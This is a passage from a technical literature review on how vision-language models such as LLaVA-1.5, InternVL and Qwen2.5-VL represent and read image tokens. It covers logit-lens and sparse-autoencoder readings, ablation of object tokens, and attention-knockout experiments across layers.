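The exact layer numbers call for some caution because the bank covers only eight layers and leaves out the input embeddings. "Layer 8" therefore means the best match among those eight. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, image tokens from every layer matched layer 16 best, which could happen if text states at that layer are close to image tokens of any kind. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic evidence that a few oversized dimensions were distorting the cosines, but their check doesn't rule out this more general closeness. Repeating the search with random vectors would help test this explanation.

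Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the early layers. They used a linear projector to connect a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model, Gemma-2-2b-it. They read the image tokens with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Other researchers had trained one autoencoder for each layer on Gemma's hidden states for text and described what activates each feature.

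Venhoff and colleagues took three measurements at every layer. The first was the reconstruction error for the $N$ image tokens,

$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i^\ell - \text{SAE}_\ell(h_i^\ell) \rVert^2,$$

where $\text{SAE}_\ell$ is the autoencoder for layer $\ell$. They also measured the share of features that were active, and asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the three strongest features matched anything in the picture. For comparison, they gave the model the relevant information as text. All three measurements converged around layer 18 of 26, and they concluded that image tokens are misaligned with language features before then.

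Much of this disagreement arises because Venhoff and colleagues compared image tokens at layer $\ell$ with text features from the same layer. If image tokens at the input resemble text from the middle layers, they will match early-layer text poorly, and the match will improve with depth, as the study found. Both studies' results are consistent with image tokens that carry readable content from the start but don't resemble early-layer text.

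This may not explain why alignment came as late as layer 18. Vector length could be another explanation. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens were longer than text tokens in all nine of the models they trained, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Unlike cosine similarity, $E_\ell$ depends on length, so a vector ten times as long with the same relative error has a squared error a hundred times as large. If Gemma's image tokens are also long, their length could account for some of their early misalignment. One could test both explanations by shrinking the input image tokens to the length of text states and applying the layer-18 autoencoder to them.

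Another reason the logit lens points to late layers is that its reference matrix comes from the end of the model. The layer where information becomes readable also depends on what one looks for. When Veikherman and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, evidence about an object's material was already strong in the early layers, while evidence about its colour and identity rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA-1.6, evidence of identity rose more gradually. I would therefore put little weight on any single layer as the point where images "become" language. The finding that middle-to-late image states contain readable object information is better supported, since each of these methods finds it in at least some models.

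### How demanding the LatentLens test is

Requiring only one of five words to fit is a low bar. If each word independently had a 2.5% chance of fitting, about 12% of image tokens would pass by luck. Krojer and colleagues found a similar rate after 100 training steps, when the projector had learned almost nothing. A rate of 68% is far above this.

With the projector trained only to answer "top" or "bottom", 38% of image tokens still passed. The words that passed were a few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", which can fit a patch without distinguishing one picture from another. So 38% may be a fairer baseline than 12% for content specific to the picture. Rating the words from one picture against a different picture would measure that baseline more directly.

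The bank may also favour LatentLens because it contains only phrases about photographs, while the other two lenses can return any token in the vocabulary, including fragments of computer code. The bank's size matters less, as 1% of it still gave 67% on three model pairs, compared with 72% for the full bank.

A fitting word also doesn't always describe the patch. In the pooled results for ten models, only 65% of the accepted words named something visible in the box, which covers nine image tokens. The rest named related ideas or things elsewhere in the picture.

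To check GPT-5's judgements, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. They agreed with it in 84.4% of cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This agreement is high enough to support a 40-point gap between methods, but not a gap of a few points. The labels also came from the people who designed the method, with fewer than two annotators per case on average.

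As a different kind of control, Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object in the picture. Among questions that LLaVA-1.6 had originally answered wrongly, they could detect both the object and its correct attribute in 86.5% without noise, but in 10.4% at the highest noise level. Their readings therefore depend on the picture, not just on which attributes are common.

### Whether readable information matters to the answer

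None of these tests shows that the model uses the information a lens reads from image tokens, a limitation Krojer and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments, models with DINOv2 had image tokens about as interpretable as those of models with CLIP or SigLIP, but their captions scored only about 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the other models. Veikherman and colleagues found readable evidence for the correct answer in most cases where their two models answered incorrectly.

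Another way to study the connection is to make image tokens more readable and see whether the answers improve. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, did this by adding the logit lens to the training loss. For an object with name $v$, let $B$ be the image tokens inside its bounding box and $O$ the rest. The extra loss is

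$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \log p(v \mid h_i^L) - \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O} \log\left(1 - p(v \mid h_i^L)\right),$$

where $p(v \mid h_i^L)$ is the logit lens probability at the final layer. It rewards the word "cat" at patches of the cat and penalises it elsewhere. They added this loss, with a weight of 0.5, to the usual loss on the answer.

Before this training, maps of the lens's readings were often poor on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki attribute this to visual information spreading from image tokens into text tokens. That explanation doesn't work when the image comes first, because image tokens take in nothing from the question. They also keep their information when they send it to later positions. Veikherman and colleagues recovered colours from Qwen2.5-VL's image tokens with an AUC of 0.94, so the tokens still held much of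 the visual information.

The extra loss made the maps much sharper. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki used them to outline objects from verbal descriptions, and LLaVA-1.5's overlap with the correct outlines on the RefCOCO test rose from 61.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 67.8%. Accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, rose from 90.0% to 92.4%. Part of the gain may come from the bounding boxes, which give the model location information that the ordinary loss does not use.

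Performance on general questions hardly changed. With the loss, LLaVA-1.5 scored 62.1 on GQA and 79.0 on VQAv2, another test of questions about photographs, compared with 61.9 and 78.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The loss applies to final-layer image states, which no other position reads, so it can affect answers only by changing the weights that produce both those states and the ones in earlier layers.

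## Where information about an object sits among the image tokens

Even if a word can be read from the image token for a patch of the shirt, the model may not use that patch to answer. To test this, researchers remove some image tokens and check whether the model can still name the object. In most of these experiments, the model usually fails when the tokens at the object and just around it are removed, but removing the same number of tokens elsewhere makes little difference.

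### Two possible locations

Neo and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that information about an object stays at the patches that show it. Joseph and Nanda had reported in 2024 that in the late layers of a ViT trained to classify photographs, the token at an object's location tended to align with the object's class. The second is that the information gathers in a few tokens that summarise the whole image. Darcet and colleagues had found background patches with unusually large norms (vector lengths) that seemed to hold information about the whole image (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2024).

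The second hypothesis is possible because the image encoder has no causal mask, so information from the shirt's patches can move to any other patch. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) reports that individual image tokens take on more complex meanings in the encoder's deeper layers, and attributes this to mixing between patches.

### Removing an object's tokens

Neo and colleagues replaced a chosen set of image tokens with the mean image token over 50,000 ImageNet photographs before the tokens entered the language model. They chose the mean because a replacement vector with an unusual norm could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the object.

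They took photographs from COCO in which the object covered about 2–4% of the picture, appeared only once, and had few other labelled objects around it. They made a copy of each photograph with noise over the object, and kept the photograph only if the model identified the object in the original but not in the copy. This left 4,318 images in which the model could not guess the object from its surroundings.

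They tested the model in three ways. They had it describe the image and checked whether the description named the object. They asked it, "Is there a [object] in this image?" And for 100 images chosen by hand, they asked a question such as "What is on the bed?" and had the model complete an answer that began "It is a". The figures below are for LLaVA-1.5 and give the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

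| Image tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two rings | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 100 | 77% | 51% | 84% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
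| High-norm | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

According to the paper's caption, a lower percentage means a stronger effect, but the columns list decreases, so a higher percentage means more damage.

Integrated gradients estimates how much each token contributes to an output, in this case the score for "Yes". It is a harder baseline than random choice because it picks tokens that appear to matter. Even so, ablating the 33 tokens at and around the object did as much damage as ablating about 100 tokens picked by integrated gradients.

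Removing the high-norm tokens had almost no effect, but this is weak evidence on its own, because there were only about three of them and removing the five tokens with the highest gradients also had little effect. The two-ring result is better evidence against the second hypothesis. That removal left most of the background in place, including any high-norm tokens there, and the model still failed to identify the object in most cases. If those tokens held a usable summary of the object, the model should have identified it more often.

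The sample may be much smaller than 4,318. Every LLaVA-1.5 percentage for descriptions and yes/no questions is a multiple of 1/39, or of 1/41 for random tokens, which would almost never happen with thousands of images. With 39 images, the 72% could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 83%. That range is still far above the 2% for random tokens, but the lead over integrated gradients in descriptions is less certain. The yes/no results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, are more informative because they fit a sample of 488. Removing the object and one ring made 86% of those answers wrong, compared with 27% for 40 gradient-chosen tokens and none for 40 random ones.

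### What the neighbours hold

When Neo and colleagues replaced only the object's own tokens, the model still named the object in two thirds of its descriptions, but it had missed every one of these objects when noise covered them in the photograph. The noise hid the object before the encoder processed the image, whereas the researchers replaced the tokens afterwards. The most likely explanation is that the encoder had already copied information about the object into nearby tokens.

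Some of the effect may arise because the outline of an object in COCO is a little too tight, which leaves the object's edge in the neighbouring patches. Noise may also mislead the model in ways that an average token does not. But the number of tokens removed can't explain the jump from 33% to 72%, because removing 40 random tokens had almost no effect.

In LLaVA-1.5, the second ring added only 5 to 13 percentage points, so most of the information the model can use sits at the object or within about one patch of it. This is roughly what "local" means in this literature, and it doesn't require each patch's token to describe only its own 14 × 14 pixels.

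The choice of pictures favours this result because it leaves out large objects, groups of the same object, busy scenes, and anything the model could infer from context, such as a racket in a tennis player's hand. In ordinary photographs, the model might still name an object correctly after losing every token near it. The tests also concern single objects, so they give little evidence of where the model finds information about the weather or the general setting.

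### Larger objects and newer models

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the ablation with 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO images, where each object covered between 0.4% and 60% of the picture. They again excluded objects that the models still reported after an editing program had painted background over them. The models had to list the objects in each picture, choosing from COCO's categories. The table gives the percentage of objects the models named correctly.

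| Image tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 65 | 83 |
| Object without its outermost tokens | 55 | 65 | 82 |
| Whole object | 19 | 31 | 33 |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 11 | 15 | 24 |
| Similar number, by integrated gradients | 44 | 49 | 71 |
| Similar number, random | 57 | 64 | 83 |
| High-norm | 59 | 65 | 83 |

The main result holds for larger objects and for a newer model with a different encoder. The object's own tokens also matter more here. Removing them cut accuracy by half to two thirds, and the ring of neighbours added less than in the earlier experiment. That makes sense if information leaks only a short way, since a larger object has more tokens far from its edge. Repeating the experiment on Pascal VOC, another collection of photographs, gave the same ordering.

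Removing an object's interior tokens made almost no difference on average, so the outermost tokens must contain enough information to identify many objects. The result is less striking because the average includes small objects, which have no interior on a grid of 24 × 24 tokens and so had nothing removed.

InternVL3.5 shows the same redundancy on a larger scale. It receives a reduced copy of the whole picture as well as detailed tiles, so most objects appear twice. Removing an object's tokens from the reduced copy lowered naming accuracy by 9.5 points and removing them from the tiles lowered it by 6.6, but removing them from both lowered it by 50.

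Schaumlöffel and colleagues also found that the yes/no format used by Neo and colleagues is prone to false positives. When asked about objects that had been edited out, the three models answered "yes" in 56–70% of cases, but included the object in a list in only 27–45%. A bias towards "yes" would explain why the yes/no column in the earlier table has the smallest decreases.

### Keeping or moving the tokens

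Ablation shows which tokens a model needs, but not whether those tokens are enough. *Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) tested whether a subset of tokens is enough for Qwen3.5-4B, a recent model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The multiple-choice questions were about small details in high-resolution photographs. After the encoder had processed the whole picture, the researchers discarded every image token outside a box around the relevant detail. The model answered 60.7% of questions correctly with only the tokens in the box, and 60.1% with all the tokens. With an equal area of other tokens, it scored 38.0%, some of which must come from guessing.

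The tokens in the box were therefore sufficient, at least for these questions. They may still have contained information from the rest of the picture, because the encoder had processed all of it.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, restored information instead of removing it. They added noise to 500 COCO images, which made LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat less likely to confirm that an object was present. They then copied activations from the clean run into the noisy run, one token type and one layer at a time. Copying the feed-forward networks' outputs had an effect first at the object's image tokens, then at the object's name in the question, and finally at the last position. This agrees with the ablations that the information starts at the object's image tokens.

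To recognise an object, the language model apparently needs the object's tokens but not their original places in the grid. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the image tokens at random, the models still named about as many objects as before: 62% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, 67% for the 13B version and 81% for InternVL3.5.

Giving an object's location does depend on where its tokens sit. After the full shuffle, the models almost never drew a correct box around an object. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied some of an object's tokens into the ring around it, the models drew larger boxes. The researchers conclude that the models find an object's extent from where its tokens are, whatever their order inside the object. Shuffling tokens only within the object lowered LLaVA-1.5's box accuracy by less than two points, which supports this conclusion, but it lowered InternVL3.5's from 73% to 38%,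 which fits less well.

A model can sometimes answer spatial questions about an object even after the object's tokens are replaced. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models where one object was in relation to another, such as to the left or behind. When they replaced the first object's tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with identical average tokens, the model's box accuracy for that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on the relation fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. When they also replaced one ring of neighbouring tokens, relation accuracy was 89.7%. They infer that the model relies on a coarse layout that extends beyond the object. However, the patch of identical tokens may have revealed the object's location, because the question already named the object and the model needed only to detect where something was missing. Results from LLaVA-1.5 7B don't help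 decide between these explanations, because it scored about 25%, or chance, on these four-way questions even with the full image.

### Where the model attends when it names a detail

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied the same question without removing any image tokens. They had InternVL2-76B describe photographs and recorded which image tokens it attended to as it named each object. They chose objects that disappeared from the description when they blocked attention from the answer to the image, so the model needed the image tokens themselves to name these objects.

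Kaduri and colleagues used an automatic segmentation tool to outline 231 objects in 68 images. They counted an object as correctly located if the strongest attention fell on it or within about one token of it. Almost 73% of the objects were correctly located in the middle layers, and fewer were in the early and late layers. LLaVA-1.5 showed a similar trend.

A high attention weight does not prove that the token's content shaped the answer. The attention peak will also sometimes fall inside a large object by chance, but that should be equally likely at every layer, so the rise in the middle layers is informative. The result complements the ablations because it comes from a much larger model and from open-ended descriptions that mention objects as small as a cyclist's shoes.

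### Few tokens match the object's name

Fan and colleagues' results seem hard to reconcile with these findings. In their nearest-embedding lookup, only about 2% of the image tokens inside the bounding boxes of COCO objects matched the object's label at the input. The share rose quickly over the first layers and settled at about 10% after layer 7. Among all image tokens, the share that matched any object in the picture stayed below 7%.

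Ablation tests whether a group of tokens together contains what the model needs, while the lookup tests whether a single token lies near one particular word. A patch of a bus may contain a wheel, a window or yellow paint, and would fail the lookup even if the model could use it to recognise the bus. A bounding box also includes background in its corners. The LatentLens results also showed that many image tokens that match no suitable word embedding do match a suitable word in context.

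A rough calculation suggests that the model does not need a token that carries an object's name at the input to identify the object. The objects Neo and colleagues tested covered 12.6 tokens on average. If 2% of those tokens matched the label, there would be 0.25 matching tokens per object, so at least three quarters of the objects would have none. Yet the test included only objects that LLaVA-1.5 had identified. The calculation assumes that the 2% rate applies to small objects too. At the later rate of 10%, there would be 1.3 matching tokens per object, so the model could still depend on a few labelled tokens after the early layers.

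Fan and colleagues suggest that models cope well with losing random image tokens because, given this sparsity, most of the lost tokens had little to contribute. Redundancy would explain it equally well. If many of an object's tokens each hold part of the evidence, the remaining tokens can make up for the lost ones, as they seemed to when only the interior of an object was missing. To separate the two explanations, one could compare removing only the object tokens that match the label with removing an equal number that do not. If the meaning sits in the few tokens that match, removing those should do far more damage.

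## What happens when attention to the image is blocked

Removing an object's tokens shows that the model needs them, but not which positions read them or at which layers. Attention knockout investigates both by leaving every token in place and blocking attention between chosen positions. Studies that use it on VLMs mostly agree about the middle and late layers, but disagree about whether the first few layers extract useful information from the image.

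### How attention knockout works

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout in 2023 to study how text-only language models recall facts. The method changes the mask $M$ in the attention formula. In this mask, row $i$ is the position that reads and column $j$ is the position it reads from. To stop a set of readers $R$ from attending to a set of sources $S$ in a given layer, the researcher sets

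$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j > i, \text{ or if } i \in R \text{ and } j \in S, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The condition $j > i$ is the ordinary causal mask. "Blocking image to question" means that $R$ contains the question tokens and $S$ the image tokens, so "image to question" gives the direction of information flow.

Kaduri and colleagues define their mask this way. Zhang and colleagues swap the two indices in their printed formula. Taken literally, the formula stops image tokens from attending to the question, which the causal mask already does, so it would change nothing. Their description and results make clear that they stopped the question from attending to the image, as intended.

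A small example shows a side effect of the method. Suppose that the input has only three tokens: an image token for the yellow shirt, the word "color" and the last position. The last position has a score of 2 for the image token, 1 for "color" and 0 for itself. Softmax gives these weights:

| | Image token | "color" | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Image blocked | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

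The weights must sum to 1, so blocking the image token triples the other two. In general, a position that keeps its connection to $j$ gives it the new weight

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{k \in S} A_{ik}}.$$

Knockout therefore removes the image's content and amplifies everything else, and either change could make the answer worse. The amplification is largest where the blocked tokens had received most of the attention.

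Researchers usually block a connection in some layers and leave it open in the others. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the connection in the blocked layers. Information may still pass through those layers when the connection is open, because the model may have been able to get the same information at another layer.

### Short answers to questions about photographs

Zhang and colleagues used about 5,500 questions of six types from GQA, all of which LLaVA-1.5-13B had answered correctly. Three types offer two options, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The others ask what two things have in common, whether either of two things is present, or where in the picture something is. For each of the model's 40 layers, the researchers blocked one connection in a window of nine layers around it. They then compared the probability of the correct answer before ($p_1$)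 and after ($p_2$):

$$\text{change} = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%.$$

| Connection blocked | Effect on the answer's probability | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | about −60% on average | 0–4 |
| Image to question | about −21% for four question types, less for two | around 10 |
| Question to last position | up to about −30% for questions about attributes with two options | middle |
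| Image to last position | almost none, except a slight fall for questions about position | – |
| Last position to itself | almost none | – |

The blocking experiments suggest that the question tokens take in visual information in two steps and that the result later passes from them to the last position. Logit lens results support the timing of this final transfer. At the last position, the probability of the lower-case answer rises from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers. In later layers, the capitalised form replaces it.

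To see what each step transfers, the researchers divided the image tokens into those inside the bounding boxes of objects mentioned in the question and the rest. Blocking the rest accounted for most of the early drop, while blocking the object tokens accounted for most of the later one. They infer that the question tokens first receive general information about the image and then the relevant details.

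This inference is stronger for the later layers than for the early ones. An object usually fills a small part of the picture, so if blocking its few tokens has a larger effect than blocking hundreds of others, their content is probably the reason. In the early layers, blocking the larger group has the larger effect, but this could also be because more attention is blocked. Zhang and colleagues got the same pattern after excluding the roughly three tokens per image with unusually large norms, but they did not compare groups of equal size.

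The layer numbers are approximate because each window covers several layers. A nine-layer window centred on layer 4 reaches layer 8, and one centred on layer 10 starts at layer 6. For one question type, the researchers tried windows of between 1 and 15 layers. The two drops were separate with narrow windows and gradually merged as the windows widened. Wider windows also caused larger drops, so the 60% figure for the first five layers depends partly on the window's width.

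Three other LLaVA models gave broadly similar results. But the early drop was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and a LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3 showed one continuous drop instead of two. In that model, the rest of the picture still mattered earlier than the objects did.

The information also goes to particular words. In the question about the door, blocking the correct option from attending to the image had a clear effect around layer 10, while blocking the wrong option had little. The answer's probability fell when the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the correct option, and rose when they stopped it from attending to the wrong one. The correct option mattered less in questions such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", where the options come in the middle and so cannot gather information from the words after them.

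Zhang and colleagues also gave Vicuna, the language model behind LLaVA, detailed captions instead of images. Blocking attention from the last position to the caption reduced the answer's probability, mainly in the lower layers. Blocking attention to the image had almost no such effect in LLaVA, so the weak connection between the image and the last position can't be explained just by the image coming before the question.

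### Descriptions of whole images

A description depends on the image for far longer than a one-word answer does, because each new word can attend to the image tokens again. Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2-76B describe 80 COCO photographs and blocked attention to the image from the question tokens, the answer tokens, or both. They seem to count about 60 question tokens, although the request is only "describe the image", so the count apparently includes the formatting around it.

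GPT-4 listed the objects in the normal description and in the one produced under knockout, and matched the two lists. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of objects in the new description that were in the original) and recall $R$ (the share of the original objects that survive):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

One photograph shows a cat in a bathroom sink. When attention from the answer to the image was blocked, the description still mentioned the cat and the sink but no longer mentioned five other objects, including the faucet and the toothpaste. Precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/7, so F1 is 0.44.

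The averages were:

| Connection blocked | Layers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image to answer | all | 0.4 |
| Image to question | all | 0 |
| Either or both | all except 20–40 | 0.75–0.81 |

A description scores only about 0.8 even when it hardly differs from the original, because it is often unclear what counts as an object. Human raters agreed with GPT-4 in about 96% of checks on whether a description mentioned an object, so GPT-4's errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

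The 0.4 is informative because the answer's words could not attend to the image, so anything correct in the answer must have come through the question tokens or from common associations between objects. The correct content was mostly the main objects and the general scene. Details disappeared or changed. For example, a military officer's white cap became black in one description.

The score of 0 is harder to interpret. In the examples the paper shows, the model replied that it could not describe images, even though the answer tokens could still get the picture's details by attending to every image token. The question tokens behaved as if there were no image, and once an answer begins with an apology, the later words tend to continue it. The result shows that the model needs the question tokens to take in something from the image, though it doesn't show how much visual detail they normally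 hold.

In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B's stored context once the model began to generate its answer. The score on MM-Vet, which includes longer answers, fell from 31.2 to 26.1, while accuracy on GQA barely changed, from 62.0 to 61.7. GQA answers are usually a single word, and the model predicts the first word from the prompt, before the removal takes effect. A method that only blocks generated words from attending to the image will therefore miss nearly all use of the image in short answers.

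### Blocking only the object's tokens

Neo and colleagues tested whether the last position gets information about an object directly from the image tokens that show it. They blocked attention in windows of about ten layers in LLaVA-1.5, using the same 100 open questions as in their ablation of image tokens. Each answer already began with "It is a". The table gives performance relative to the unblocked model, where 1 means no loss.

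| Blocked from the last position | 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other image tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last position evidently reads the object's tokens, mostly in the middle-to-late layers. But the model kept two thirds of its performance when the last position could not attend to those tokens at any layer. When the same researchers replaced the tokens with an average vector, 87% of the answers became wrong. So most of the information the model needs must be able to reach the last position through other positions.

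Information about the object could most obviously reach the last position through the question tokens, but it could also travel through the words "It is a". The last position is at the end of that phrase, and the knockout still let the earlier words attend to the object, so the remaining performance includes any contribution from information they passed on.

Neo and colleagues also tested whether the model gathers a summary of the image in the last row of image tokens, as Basu and colleagues had suggested in 2024. Blocking attention between that row and all the other image tokens had no effect at any layer. A sliding-window repeat of the experiment on LLaVA-Phi-3 gave results similar to those for LLaVA-1.5.

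The results on the last position differ from those of Zhang and colleagues mainly in emphasis. Blocking even the most damaging window in the table lowers performance by less than a fifth. Naming an unknown object may also require more direct reading than choosing between two options already in the question. Later experiments that replace hidden states or reroute attention compare the two paths more directly.

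### Do the early layers take in the image?

Zhang and colleagues found their largest effect in layers 0 to 4, and Yin, Si and Wang (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*. They stopped the question tokens from attending to the image in either the first five or the last five layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA and A-OKVQA. They measured how often the prediction stayed the same and how much the five most probable next tokens overlapped with those of the unblocked model. Blocking attention in the first five layers changed the predictions far more than blocking it in the last five or blocking the image from randomly chosen tokens.

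Yin and colleagues conclude that the question tokens receive most of the visual information in the early layers. They compare only the first five layers with the last five, so their results cannot show that the early layers transfer more than the middle ones.

Kaduri and colleagues found that the early layers contribute only marginally. In InternVL2-76B, blocking attention from the question and answer to the image in layers 0 to 19 caused almost no loss in performance, as long as both could attend to it in layers 20 to 40. This held even though attention to image tokens was heavy in the first five or so layers.

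*VisiPruner* describes three stages. In the shallow layers, the model identifies the kind of task from the text, while the image tokens are passive attention sinks, which draw attention but contribute little content. In the middle layers, a few image tokens supply the information needed to answer the question. In the deep layers, the model shapes the wording of its answer and no longer needs the image.

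The evidence that the shallow layers recognise the task comes from the logit lens at the last position. For a question that began "How many cars", the lens gave "number" at layer 10. This example illustrates task recognition but doesn't show that the shallow layers do nothing else.

Fan and colleagues ran a better test of the claim that the image tokens are passive, one that separates the two effects of knockout, the loss of content and the amplification of other tokens. They picked one image token at random and moved all the attention that text tokens gave to the image onto it. In the example with three tokens, the image had a weight of 0.67. If hundreds of image tokens had shared that weight, the chosen token would now receive all of it, and the weights on the text would not change. The text tokens therefore lose the content of the other 575 image tokens without any of the text being amplified.

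The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA, which is 61.95 without any intervention.

| Layers changed | All image tokens blocked | Attention moved to one image token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–7 | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| Middle layers | 51.73 | 49.42 |

In the early layers, redirecting the blocked attention to a random image token prevents nearly all of the damage. This doesn't help in the middle layers, so the model depends on the content of particular tokens there.

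Averaged over four benchmarks and the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, masking the left half of the image token sequence in the shallow layers left the score at 72.6, and masking the right half left it at 72.4. Masking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention made almost no difference, and masking the other 90% lowered the score only to 71.5. Masking all the image tokens in layer 1 lowered it to 65.2, but masking them all in layers 2 to 7 gave 72.1. The model seems to need some image token to attend to in layer 1, after which the system message can absorb the attention instead.

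These results suggest another reading of the early drop that Zhang and colleagues found. Most of the early attention to the image probably goes to patches outside the object's box, because there are more of them. Blocking them would amplify the text tokens the most, whether or not those patches hold a "general impression" of the picture. The figures from Neo and colleagues fit this reading. Blocking the tokens away from the object caused a 12% drop in layers 1–10 but none in layers 5–14, so the drop seems to depend on the first four layers. With only 100 questions, this is suggestive at best.

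Amplification may not be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues describe setting the attention weights themselves to 0. If they did this after softmax and without rescaling, the other weights stayed the same, yet the predictions still changed. Image tokens may add a similar vector to the text tokens whatever the picture shows, and the later layers may rely on it. A single random image token could supply that vector, which would explain why moving the attention works. Fan and colleagues report that the value vectors of image and text tokens differ markedly at the start of the model, which fits this explanation.

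The evidence suggests only that LLaVA-1.5 doesn't need the early layers to read the details of the picture. The rescue doesn't rule out that some picture-specific information moves early, because the middle layers were still open in these tests and the model could have collected there whatever it missed before.

### Whether task, measure, window or model explains the disagreement

Part of the gap comes from how researchers measure the damage. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 and knockout lowers it to 0.36. Zhang and colleagues would record a 60% fall, but the answer may still be the most probable one, in which case accuracy would not change. On GQA, blocking the first two layers lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by only about 4.5 points. Object F1 is even less sensitive to small changes in probability, since a description can change its wording and still mention the same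 objects.

The effect also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller early drop in the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 than in the 13B version. In InternVL2-76B, Kaduri and colleagues blocked the early layers completely, without moving the attention elsewhere, and the descriptions stayed about as good. LLaVA-1.5 seems more sensitive to this disruption. Size is one possible reason, but InternVL2 also differs in its encoder, its training and the number of image tokens it receives.

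The type of window does not explain the conflict. Kaduri and colleagues sometimes blocked attention to the image in every layer from a given one onward, and those curves are hard to compare with results from a sliding window. But when they left only layers 20 to 40 open, they blocked far more layers than Zhang and colleagues ever did at once, and still found less damage. Blocking more layers should do more damage, so accounting for the difference in windows makes the disagreement larger.

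The effect of the task is harder to assess. Questions with two options and requests for a description place different demands on the question tokens, and nobody has compared them on one model with one measure. But Fan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used GQA, and they still disagree about what the early drop means. Within GQA, at least, their dispute is about what blocking does to attention. *VisiPruner*'s experiment tests this directly, and its results favour disrupted attention over lost visual detail as the explanation for the drop.

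### The middle and late layers

The studies agree much more about the middle of the model, once their layer numbers are adjusted for the models' different depths.

| Study | Model | Layers | Where reading the image matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | around 10, for relevant objects |
| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B | 80 | 20–40 |
| Kaduri and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 4–20 |
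| Fan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 9–15 |
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 15–24, for the last position |

Most of these ranges include layers between a quarter and a half of the way through the model. The range from Neo and colleagues is later, as expected, because it concerns only what the last position reads.

In layers 9 to 15, the model depends heavily on the content of a small number of image tokens. When Fan and colleagues masked the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention in these layers, GQA accuracy fell from 61.95 to 54.09. Masking the 10% that received the least attention left accuracy almost unchanged at 61.93. In the first two layers, the model could do without the most attended tokens, so attention weights are a better indication of which tokens the model uses in the middle layers than in the early ones.

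The transfer ends gradually. Dropping all image tokens from layer 20 onward lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy to 59.13, but blocking them in layer 20 alone gave 61.66, so the layers just after 20 must still use some information from the image. Dropping the tokens from layer 26 onward had little effect (61.91), and the same was true in InternVL2-76B from about layer 40. Many pruning methods take advantage of this by removing image tokens partway through the model.

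Fan and colleagues also suggest that image tokens add noise in the late layers, because blocking them in layer 26 alone gave a slightly lower score (61.40) than dropping them from that layer onward. A half-point difference on one benchmark is weak evidence for this.

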